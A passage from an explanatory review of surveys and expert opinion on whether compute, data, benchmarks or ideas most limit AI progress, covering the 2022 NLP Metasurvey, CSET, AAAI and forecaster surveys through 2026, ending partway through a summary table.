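Some of these biases may cancel out. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, compared with 31% in Europe, and people who thought so were less critical of scaling. Americans were overrepresented, which probably made the sample more favorable to scaling than the ACL's membership. If academics were also overrepresented, that probably had the opposite effect, but nobody knows what share of active ACL authors are academics. Chance matters less than these biases, since in a random sample of 327 people it would shift a percentage by at most about five points in either direction.

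### The answers and the predictions

The table gives shortened versions of the statements that bear most on what limits progress.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on optimizing benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
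| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Text-only benchmarks can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
| Some important problems will require strong assumptions that experts build into the model | 51% | 37% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% |
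| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 77% | 61% |
| Recent large-scale modelling is a significant step towards artificial general intelligence | 57% | 57% |

The survey's largest gap between expected and actual opinion was on scaling existing techniques. Respondents expected the field to be almost evenly split, but five out of six disagreed with the statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that NLP researchers accept Sutton's Bitter Lesson much less than they think their colleagues do. They suggest that public discussion gave a misleading impression because it paid so much attention to scaling at the time. Google had announced PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, weeks earlier. Respondents may also have expected more people from industry to take part.

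Part of the gap comes from how the team calculated the average predictions. The team used the midpoint of each range, so people who chose a range at random would, on average, pull the prediction towards 50%. This makes lopsided opinion look less lopsided, which may have happened with the 17% and the 88%. Random guesses can't explain the gap for the two statements about linguistic structure and built-in assumptions, because respondents split evenly on those but predicted that fewer than 40% would agree.

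Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In an earlier version of the paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) compare how accurately people predicted their colleagues' views with how confident they were in those predictions. The 5% who called themselves completely confident were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, the worst of any group. Those who were only slightly confident did best, but they were still off by 18.5 points on average, so a researcher's statement that "everyone in NLP thinks" something about scaling deserves little weight.

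The 88% result on benchmarks is striking, but the 36% result is more relevant to construct validity. Nearly two thirds of respondents doubted that any text-only benchmark could show how well a model understands language, even in principle. About half thought a model could learn to understand language from text alone, so some respondents must have held both views.

The team also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most common answer, chosen by 33% of respondents, was problem formulation and task design, which means deciding what problems to work on and how to set them up. Hardware and data scaling came second with 27%. Just under a fifth chose algorithmic improvements, just under a fifth chose data procurement and labelling, and 3% gave another answer.

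Respondents didn't expect this result. Only 12% predicted that problem formulation would come first, and on average they ranked it third. Most of the attention has gone to this surprise, but problem formulation led by only 33% to 27%, or about 20 people. Chance could well produce a gap that size even in a random sample. The result is therefore weak evidence that more NLP researchers valued problem formulation than valued scaling, though it is good evidence that many valued problem formulation.

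### One dispute, but no clear camps

Michael and colleagues measured how answers to different statements correlated, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Among statements from different parts of the survey, the strongest correlation (0.43) was between agreeing that there was too much focus on scale and agreeing that private firms had too much influence. People who complained about scale were also more likely to call the carbon footprint of large models a major concern (0.38). Their objections were therefore partly about who controlled the research and how it affected the environment, and such objections can be right even if scaling works very well.

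The same respondents also tended to complain about both scale and benchmarks. Many of them seem to have disliked one style of research, in which a team trains a bigger model and reports a higher score. Debates about what limits AI usually treat compute and benchmarks as rival answers, but someone can want less of this research without having a view on which input is scarcest.

Respondents who thought that a model trained only on text could understand language were more likely to think that scaling had brought artificial general intelligence closer (0.42) and would solve practically any NLP problem (0.30). They were less likely to think that the field focused too much on scale (−0.35) or that linguistic structure was necessary (−0.38). Michael and colleagues call the two sides "LM optimists" and "LM pessimists", where LM stands for language model.

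They also checked whether the respondents fell into such camps, using principal component analysis, which finds patterns of answers that vary together. The largest pattern separated supporters of large-scale modelling from opponents, but it accounted for only 11.7% of the variation among respondents. The next three patterns each accounted for about 4% to 6%, and it took 34 patterns to cover 80%. The analysis also included many details such as respondents' countries and job types, which spread the variation more thinly. Even so, a person's view on scale did not very reliably predict their views on benchmarks, linguistics or the value of NLP research.

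Differences between academic and industry researchers were modest. In academia, 82% thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% in industry. Academics were also more likely to favor ideas from other disciplines (85%, compared with 68% in industry). Both differences are consistent with the interests of the two groups.

The papers don't give percentages by sector for the statements on scaling or benchmarks, but the reported correlations put a rough upper limit on the difference between sectors. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between a respondent's background and an answer. The weakest is 0.19, and none involves scale or benchmarks, so the correlation between sector and those views can't be stronger than 0.19. With 22% of respondents in industry, that means a gap of at most about 20 percentage points on "too much focus on scale" and about 15 on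 benchmarks. The same method gives about 25 points for private influence, close to the actual gap of 24.

This calculation suggests that at most about a third of industry respondents agreed that scaling would solve practically any important problem. But these respondents were an unusual part of industry, because 62% of them described their jobs as publication-oriented. People whose job is to publish at ACL conferences may see the field quite differently from engineers who run the largest training runs at frontier labs, and the survey offers very little information about those engineers.

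### What the wording leaves open

The 88% who agreed that the field "focuses too much on optimizing performance on benchmarks" were judging how researchers spend their time. The survey included no statement about whether benchmarks were what limited progress. Some respondents may have agreed because they thought the tests were bad and should be replaced, while others may have thought the tests were fine but wanted more work on theory or on how people actually use language technology.

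The 72% who saw too much focus on scale could likewise include people who held the compute view. Someone could believe that compute was driving almost all progress at the frontier and still think that a university field with a few GPUs per researcher should work on something else.

The statement about solving practically any important problem has a different weakness. It is so strong that a respondent who thought scaling would solve 95% of the important problems should have disagreed with it. Many respondents probably held a similar view, since 57% saw recent large-scale modelling as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. 27% chose hardware and data scaling as the source of the most influential advances, but only 17% thought scaling would be enough, so some respondents must have expected scaling to matter most but still fall short somewhere.

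The answers also don't separate compute from data. The 17% statement refers to "resources (i.e., compute and data)", and the question on future advances combines "hardware and data scaling" in one option and lists "data procurement and labeling practices" as another. A researcher who thought more text was the key would probably have chosen the first option, while one who wanted better-labelled examples would have chosen the second. Together the two options drew about 45%, but the survey doesn't show how many of those respondents were thinking mainly about hardware.

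Some respondents pointed out that the statement about dubious research has at least two readings. It could mean that most papers are unsound, with confused questions and meaningless results. It could also mean that most findings are unimportant or don't hold up in other settings. People say the second about many sciences, so only the first suggests that NLP had an unusual problem.

Each statement also took a position, and all respondents saw the same wording. Pollsters sometimes give half the sample the opposite wording to check whether people tend to agree with whatever they are shown. Michael and colleagues considered this but decided it would complicate the analysis too much. They advise readers to treat the answers as partly what respondents believe and partly a way of showing which side they are on. This matters less for the comparison with predictions, because respondents predicted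 how colleagues would respond to the same wording.

Most of the statements concern the field as a whole, so they are little help in judging whether researchers had enough compute for their own projects. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) describes a separate survey, which collected 312 responses from the ACL community in July 2021 about access to computing resources, the environmental effects of experiments, and how expensive experiments affect peer review. A researcher could reasonably complain in that survey about having too few GPUs for a project and complain a year later that the field cared too much about scale.

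### The scaling question four years later

By the time their paper appeared at the ACL's 2023 conference, Michael and colleagues were already wondering whether opinions had changed. OpenAI had released GPT-4, and some researchers had argued that it was a step towards artificial general intelligence. Training on more data had brought further gains, but the best models also used techniques introduced since the survey, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles and then learns from the results. The main disagreement today about how to judge the 17% was therefore visible within a year.

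Since then, the systems have improved far more than most people expected. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents do freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent at the time managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

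Progress in mathematics has gone further. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, had reached 94% by September 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd, who reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had predicted 32% by the end of the year, and he was more optimistic than most forecasters.

Neither benchmark existed when the NLP researchers answered, and neither was designed to measure NLP. They are still relevant because an agent completing a freelance project has to understand the client's instructions, work out what is missing and produce something the client can use. These were among the hardest problems in NLP in 2022.

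No result from 2026 could prove the 83% wrong, because the statement allowed for any resources that might exist this century. It also required scaling to solve every important problem, and on the Remote Labor Index the best system still fell short of the human professional on more than half the projects. Handling languages with very little written text remains a plausible example of an important NLP problem that more chips alone won't solve.

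The results do count heavily against a weaker belief that many of the 83% probably held, that large language models were close to the limit of what they could do. Scaling worked much better than the survey's respondents expected. At fivefold growth a year, the training compute of frontier models rose roughly a thousandfold between mid-2022 and late 2026. Over that period, systems built around large text-predicting networks kept improving at tasks that many researchers had thought would need something else.

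Half of the researchers thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar or meaning. That prediction has held up badly so far. The recipe that Yao described in 2025 has no separate component for grammar, and the field has progressed rapidly for four years without a return to linguistics. Some problems may still need such a component.

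In a related 2022 forecast, 61% of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results of the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found this surprising, because the most-cited systems of 2022 borrowed little from those fields beyond loose ideas of neurons and attention that were already much more than 50 years old. The forecast could still come true, but little about current systems suggests it will.

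On another reading, the 83% were right, because they rejected the claim that *existing* techniques would be enough, and the techniques have since changed. After 2022, developers taught models to reason at length before answering and trained them on graded tasks and expert demonstrations. If Davidson is right that reinforcement learning made up for a shortage of good text in 2025, a lab that had only scaled up its 2022 methods would have done worse.

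Mathematics suits these newer methods particularly well because a program can check many of the answers, so a model can practise on a large number of problems. Freelance work is harder to grade, which may partly explain why the best score is 94% on FrontierMath but only 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. However, the benchmarks differ in so many other ways that the comparison isn't strong evidence.

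Much depends on what counts as a new technique. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and by early 2022 OpenAI had already used it to train language models on human ratings. Researchers at Google had shown that models did better on hard questions when they wrote out intermediate steps. A supporter of scaling can say that labs applied far more compute and data to existing methods. A sceptic can answer that making the combination work took years of research, and that a larger budget could not have produced the result in 2022.

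The sceptic has the better argument about the wording, since "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" doesn't naturally describe methods that researchers were still inventing. But the supporter of scaling was much closer to the truth about where to put money and effort in 2022. The newer methods have added to the value of scale rather than replacing it, because they work by improving large pretrained models and use enormous amounts of compute themselves.

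To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a model with 2022 methods and 2026 amounts of compute and text, and compare it with current systems. Labs have little commercial reason to spend that much on outdated methods.

### The other forecasts

The largest group of respondents expected problem formulation and task design to produce the most influential advances by 2032. That prediction looks more plausible than it did in 2022 if task design includes designing tasks for reinforcement learning, on which labs now spend heavily.

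Probably few respondents had this in mind. They were mostly academics, and in their field a new task usually meant a dataset and a leaderboard. Those who chose data procurement could cite the same development, because labs buy many of the tasks from suppliers. Those who chose hardware and data scaling can point to the thousandfold growth in training compute. The options overlap so much that three of the four groups could plausibly claim in 2032 to have been right.

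In 2022, 86% of respondents expected industry to produce the most widely cited papers of the following decade. Thirty percent expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and job opportunities would fall by at least half from their peak, and 62% expected one within 30 years. Companies have instead greatly increased their spending on language models. The "success catastrophe" that Resnik described in the 2026 keynote reported by Language Log is nearly the opposite of what these respondents feared. However, Michael and colleagues noted that a winter might arrive because a few rich companies take over the research, or because NLP merges with the rest of AI. Either could still happen while AI as a whole keeps growing.

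The predictions about colleagues allow another test. On some factual questions, a well-informed minority knows the right answer and knows that most people will get it wrong. Drazen Prelec and colleagues showed in 2017 that the best choice in such cases is the answer that is more popular than people predicted, and that choosing it can beat a simple majority vote. Michael and colleagues mention this rule but warn that it has a mixed record with forecasts.

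By this rule, the surprisingly popular opinions of 2022 were that scaling existing techniques would not be enough, that linguistic structure would be necessary, and that problem formulation would matter most. The first is right if read strictly, events have given little support to the second, and the third may prove right. A forecaster who relied on the rule in 2022 would probably have underestimated how much language models would improve. Researchers were privately more sceptical of scaling than their public reputation suggested, but the view they were reputed to hold was more accurate on the main question of how much scaling could achieve.

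### Later surveys

Nobody seems to have put the same questions to the same community since, so it is hard to know how many respondents have changed their minds. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest survey, with 303 complete responses from researchers in NLP, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience. Only 29% regarded current NLP systems as intelligent, and 16.2% considered developing intelligent systems a goal of their research. Those who had that goal were more likely to call current systems intelligent.

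The 29% doesn't show that opinion had turned against language models, even though 51% said in 2022 that a text-only model could understand language. The 2022 question was about what some model could do with enough data and compute, while Højer and colleagues asked about systems that already existed. "Intelligent" may also be a more demanding word than "understand". The respondents agreed most on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria for intelligence, and a person can be impressed by a system's results while doubting that it generalizes well.

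The low share who want to build intelligent systems is perhaps more useful. If five out of six researchers in these fields have other goals, many will judge progress by something other than what the most capable model can do. A linguist who wants to know how children learn grammar, for example, could find the past four years rather disappointing.

Other surveys have been narrower. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports the views of 155 researchers on collecting data from people now that crowdworkers can have a language model do the task. According to the paper, recent surveys of the NLP community had between 135 and 327 respondents, and the Metasurvey had the most. All of these samples are small, and people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. In June 2026 the president of the ACL (2026) sent members a short questionnaire to prepare for her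 annual address, and gave them four days to reply.

Changes of opinion would be hard to measure even with an exact repeat of the Metasurvey, because the community has changed. Many NLP researchers now publish at general machine-learning conferences, and new authors are less likely than before to publish mainly with the ACL. If those who left were the most enthusiastic about large models, a new survey of ACL authors might find more scepticism about scaling even if nobody had changed their mind.

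## What other AI researchers, lab staff, forecasters and policy analysts believe

In June 2022, a team at CSET asked AI researchers across the United States what their own projects needed. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) report in *Resource Democratization: Is Compute the Binding Constraint on AI Research?* that most of these researchers worried more about people and data than about compute. But the survey mainly measured what held back individual researchers, few of whom were training the most capable models.

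### US AI researchers

The team drew its sample from a list of 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, plus 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two thirds of the people who finished the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry. CSET also gathered 47 responses through personal networks but left them out of the published results. Including them does not change the main findings.

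Each person chose the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, then rated how important different factors were to its success. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data".

Those phrases set different standards. Any research takes specialized knowledge, but plenty of good research takes only a moderate amount of compute. Someone whose project depended on four GPUs could truthfully say that large amounts of compute had not mattered. People may also give skill more credit when much of it is their own. The near tie between compute and data is more informative, since both phrases describe things many projects can do without.

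In the same survey, 52% of respondents said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers if their project's budget doubled. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. These answers depend on prices as well as needs. For example, 82% of the academics used computers on their own institution's premises, and 46% used nothing else. A researcher with free access to a university cluster has little reason to spend a grant on compute, even if the cluster is too small.

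The questions about changed plans are better evidence because they concern what respondents had done. Over the previous two years, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Forty-three percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason, so compute shortages seem to have made projects smaller more often than they stopped them.

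People also plan around shortages, so the shortages never show up as rejected projects. One respondent would have loved more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked", and had several lifetimes' worth of them. This works for that researcher, but the field might have gained more from projects that nobody with four GPUs would think of starting.

When Gelles and colleagues asked about the whole field, respondents rated compute much more highly. The table gives the share of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress over the past decade or would drive it over the next.

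| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant, and the table omits respondents who agreed, but not strongly. Many respondents seem to have accepted Sutton's account of the past but expected the future to be different. The decade they were predicting runs to 2032. So far it has brought both a huge increase in training compute and new training methods that depend on it, so it is hard to say whether the 53% or the 40% had the better judgement.

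Academics and people in industry reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, and were about equally worried that a lack of compute would hold them back in future. GPU-hours are a crude measure, because an hour on a cheap, old chip counts as much as an hour on the best one. Academics had spent less money, and more of them said their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. In both groups, the people who already used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough.

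Respondents could also pick the resources they would like the government to provide. Grants received 325 votes, computing resources 268 and data 238. Compute ranked above data even though a shortage of data had stopped more projects. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers value flexibility, since they can use compute for almost anything, whereas a dataset chosen by someone else may not suit their project.

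NLP was the second-largest field in the survey, with 143 people to computer vision's 151, though people could name more than one field. Gelles and colleagues list language modellers among the groups with distinct needs or preferences, but consider the numbers too small to support strong conclusions. The survey is therefore a poor guide to whether NLP researchers feel the shortage of compute more or less than other AI researchers do.

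Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limits progress towards more general models, but say this affects only a small minority of AI researchers. That minority builds the most capable systems, so for anyone interested in those systems, the concession matters more than the percentages.

### Machine-learning authors worldwide

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) came closer to asking what most limits AI progress. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, about 15% of those they contacted. The journal version, published by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues under the same title, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That makes a skewed sample less likely, though people with strong opinions about the future of AI may still have been keener to answer.

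For one question, respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade if one input had been halved. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, effort put into training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced AI progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least.

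CSET's respondents also ranked compute first for the past decade and put researchers and algorithms near the bottom. But the differences in Grace and colleagues' results were fairly small. Their respondents thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

The inputs are hard to compare because "half" meant something different for compute. To match earlier surveys, Grace and colleagues asked what would have happened if computing costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price of a calculation had actually fallen 100-fold, for example, half as far would be a 10-fold fall, and a dollar would buy only a tenth as much computing at the end of the period as it really did. Funding and researcher effort were only cut by half. Compute may therefore have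 come first partly because respondents were asked to imagine a larger cut to it.

On the other hand, the question was only about prices. According to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, most of the growth in the largest training runs came from developers using more chips and spending more on them. A respondent who took the question literally would have assumed that growth still happened, or counted it under funding. So the wording could have made compute look either more or less important than respondents believed.

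Grace and colleagues also warn that some respondents may have misunderstood the question. For every input, surprisingly many answered that halving it would have made no difference or wiped out all the progress. If such answers were about equally common for each input, they would have pulled the averages closer together, so the inputs may differ in importance more than the averages show.

The same survey shows how much wording can matter. Respondents gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. Few people had ever thought about the effect of halving an input, so estimates of it are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

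Five years earlier, in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) had asked about the effect of more compute instead of less. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Of the 164 people who gave complete responses, 51.2% expected that giving all researchers unlimited compute would at least double the rate of AI progress.

This result supports the compute view less strongly than it seems to, because unlimited compute is an extremely large increase and almost half the respondents thought even that would not double the rate of progress. They must have expected something else to become scarce soon afterwards, as text does in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula when a developer keeps enlarging the model. The survey had no matching question about unlimited data or talent. The compute question also appeared on the same page as OpenAI's chart of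 rapidly growing training compute, which may have made compute seem more important.

These respondents also gave the trend in that chart, a doubling of training compute about every three and a half months, a combined chance of more than 75% of continuing for ten years. Growth has instead slowed to about half its earlier yearly rate. Experts who thought compute was important still predicted its growth poorly.

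### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose members work in all branches of AI, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, 67% from people in academia and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students, and just over half lived in North America.

The best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to van der Weij in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is narrower than the question, which was about current AI approaches in general.

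The 76% rejected the claim that scaling is enough, as did most NLP researchers in the Metasurvey. Both groups could still have expected scaling to bring most of the remaining progress. A person can also think that compute is the scarcest input today and that general intelligence will eventually need a new idea.

Other answers suggest what AAAI's respondents thought was missing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered on embodied AI, which gives a system a physical body such as a robot, 75% considered embodiment important for the future of AI research.

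These percentages cover only the respondents who chose to answer questions on the topic. Just over 55% of all respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI. Researchers who have long worked on logic are probably more likely to answer questions about reasoning, and more likely to think that reasoning needs logic.

Unlike the Metasurvey, the AAAI survey also included a statement that bears directly on the benchmark view. Seventy-five percent of respondents agreed that researchers' failure to evaluate AI systems rigorously enough is holding the field back, 17% were neutral, and 8% disagreed. Asked for the biggest challenge in evaluation, 40% chose a lack of suitable methods, 26% the difficulty of seeing inside AI systems, and 18% the cost and time involved.

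This is the clearest evidence that the benchmark view has wide support outside NLP, but it doesn't show that most AI researchers consider evaluation the main limit, because many things can impede progress at once and people who care about evaluation were probably more likely to answer questions about it. Neither CSET's list of factors nor Grace and colleagues' list of inputs included benchmarks or evaluation, so respondents who considered them the main limit couldn't say so in those surveys.

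### Lab staff and people who study automated research

Surveys of conference authors reach few people who work on the largest models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the others worked at other companies or non-profits.

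The interviews were about AI systems that could do AI research, and what might stop them from doing so. Interviewees mentioned at least one possible constraint in 16 of the interviews. They mentioned compute in 11, and a shortage or poor quality of data in five. Some saw the lack of compute as an engineering problem that developers could solve by building more, while others thought that physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

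Compute also came up in ten interviews during discussion of whether a lab would sell access to an AI that was good at research. A chip that serves customers can't run experiments at the same time, so a lab might keep such a system to itself. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is roughly right, a lab would have a strong reason to want more chips even with no customers.

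One lab researcher saw no limit "other than maybe data". Another said human time was a massive constraint now, but would stop being one once models could reliably judge their own answers. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be the harder part for AI.

Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can easily produce a long list of ideas. This is close to the argument that good tests are scarce. The compute view and the benchmark view describe the same problem here, because good judgement is more valuable when a lab lacks the compute to try every idea.

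The counts of 11 and five cover only what people happened to mention. Field and colleagues let the conversation range freely, so someone who never mentioned data may still have considered it important. The counts also combine all 25 people, so they don't show whether lab staff raised compute more often than professors did. Field and colleagues report that most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while the academics were more divided and several expected major obstacles.

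The sample leaned towards people with an interest in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the participants through papers or workshops on self-improving AI. Ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. One author developed the categories alone, so no second reader checked the count of 11.

Lab insiders don't all say publicly that compute is the main limit. Yao thought good targets were scarcer than compute, and Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by the time of his interview, thought ideas were. Both accept that a lab needs a great deal of compute to build the best system. The labs' spending on chips is probably a better guide to their collective judgement than any of these statements, though much of that spending is for serving customers.

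### Forecasters and safety researchers

Forecasters answer many surveys, but most of the questions are about when something will happen. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which respondents predicted when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected it by 2028.

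A superforecaster's answer of 2028 doesn't show whether they are counting on more chips, better algorithms or better training tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, adds that experts have no track record at predicting general intelligence, so it is hard to know how much to trust their answers.

The evidence about which inputs forecasters consider important comes mostly from a few well-known writers. Cotra and Davidson built their models around compute, adjusted for better software, and *GATE* does the same. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress had reached about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Before accounting for research done by AI, they expected progress to slow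 as training compute and human labour grew more slowly. So even this group treats human research labour as a main input alongside compute. These writers also influence one another and may not represent forecasters as a whole.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce artificial general intelligence. Safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI from causing harm, averaged 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for engineers. Across all groups, 27% agreed.

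The gap is large, but the group of safety researchers seems to have been tiny. Their average on this statement, 3.57, matches 25/7, and their averages on four other statements also match multiples of 1/7, as they would in a group of seven people. In a group that small, one person moving from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would lower the average by more than half a point. The statement also doesn't cover whether compute, data or something else would lead to general intelligence within the existing paradigms.

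Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that someone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take between six and 18 months to come true would have done well.

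The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He also greatly underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. He predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

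Researchers' doubts about the speed of AI progress should therefore carry less weight, but the same doesn't follow for their doubts about which input is scarce. A person might have expected slow progress because they underestimated the supply of chips, the value of new training methods, or how far models could learn from problems with checkable answers. These mistakes would have produced similar forecasts, so Todd's comparison can't show which one a person made.

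Todd's own explanation is that progress had sped up after 2024 and he hadn't known whether this would last. People still disagree about how much of the speedup came from compute. In March 2025 he named four drivers of progress that he expected to keep working through 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, letting models use more compute on each problem, and the software that turns a model into an agent. All four were still working in October 2026. The first three need a lot of compute, but two of the four had been fairly minor parts of language-model development a few years earlier.

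His scoring has other limits. It covers a short period, and he graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. Many of the questions concerned AI companies' revenue or benchmarks, which labs try hard to improve on. Most forecasters correctly predicted that GDP and employment would not yet have changed much. A critic of benchmarks could point out that forecasters did worst on test scores and famous mathematics problems and best on economic effects, as one would expect from Yao's utility problem.

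### Policy analysts

Policy analysts also have to consider which inputs a government can influence. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the case for compute by comparing it to oil and steel production in earlier periods, because compute is scarce, concentrated in few hands, possible to control, and useful in both business and war.

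The essay calls compute a major bottleneck for AI, and cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. That ratio doesn't show that another dollar of compute would achieve more than another dollar of salary, because a company that divided its budget well would get about the same from an extra dollar of either. The essay also points out that better results have gone with more training compute for over a decade, but algorithms and data improved over the same period.

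IAPS has a stronger argument about control, which is that a government can count chips and block their export but can hardly recall a published algorithm. Compute is also concentrated, with the United States holding about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15%. TSMC makes an estimated 90% of leading-edge logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print them. Compute could therefore be the most useful thing for a government to control even if something else were limiting progress.

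Some analysts think chip controls will backfire. John Villasenor argued for the Brookings Institution that scarcity encourages innovation, and that US restrictions had led Chinese companies to develop training methods that use compute very efficiently. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) accepts that the restrictions had this effect on some companies, but replies that if having less compute were an advantage overall, companies would be selling their chips, and universities, which have few chips, would produce more new algorithms.

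IAPS also argues that efficiency doesn't make compute less valuable. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, matched the performance of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 for roughly a tenth of the training cost. But when training gets cheaper, developers train larger models and serve more users, so their compute use keeps growing. This is a good answer to people who expect efficiency to end the demand for chips, but a weaker one to Villasenor, because a rival with better algorithms could still catch up using fewer chips than policymakers assumed when they set the controls.

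In the policy report on its survey, however, CSET concludes that compute "cannot be viewed as an all-purpose lever for promoting AI progress", and that talent is in some ways more important. It recommends that governments combine policies on compute with policies to train and attract researchers. It also warns that offering compute to everyone could widen the gap between researchers, since those who already use a lot of it are best placed to use more.

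Lohn and Musser, two of the report's five authors, had given similar advice in their earlier forecast that compute growth would soon become unaffordable. That forecast underestimated how much investors would pay, but the advice to invest in people doesn't depend on it, because the survey provides separate evidence that US researchers often lack colleagues and data.

Much of the apparent conflict between Gelles and colleagues and IAPS arises because they address different policies. Gelles and colleagues were considering proposals to spend $2.25 billion on a national AI resource for US researchers, and a survey of US researchers is good evidence about how those researchers would use it. IAPS is mainly concerned with competition between countries over the most capable systems, and Gelles and colleagues themselves say that compute is a limit for those systems.

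Experts still disagree about how much export controls can achieve. CSET expects restrictions on compute to hold back some kinds of AI research more than others. That is probably true, but it is only a partial objection, since the restrictions target the research that uses the most compute. CSET surveyed nobody working under such restrictions, so its survey can't show how well researchers get round them. A survey of Chinese researchers would be more useful here.

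### The answers side by side

The surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so the percentages below can't be compared directly. The results on general intelligence are about whether current methods will be enough to reach it, and those on budgets are about what individual researchers would buy.

| Community | Question | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP researchers | Will scaling existing techniques solve practically any important NLP problem? | May–June 2022 | 17% agreed | Michael and colleagues |
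| US AI researchers | What would you do first with a doubled budget? | June 2022 | 52% would hire; about a fifth would buy compute | Gelles and colleagues |
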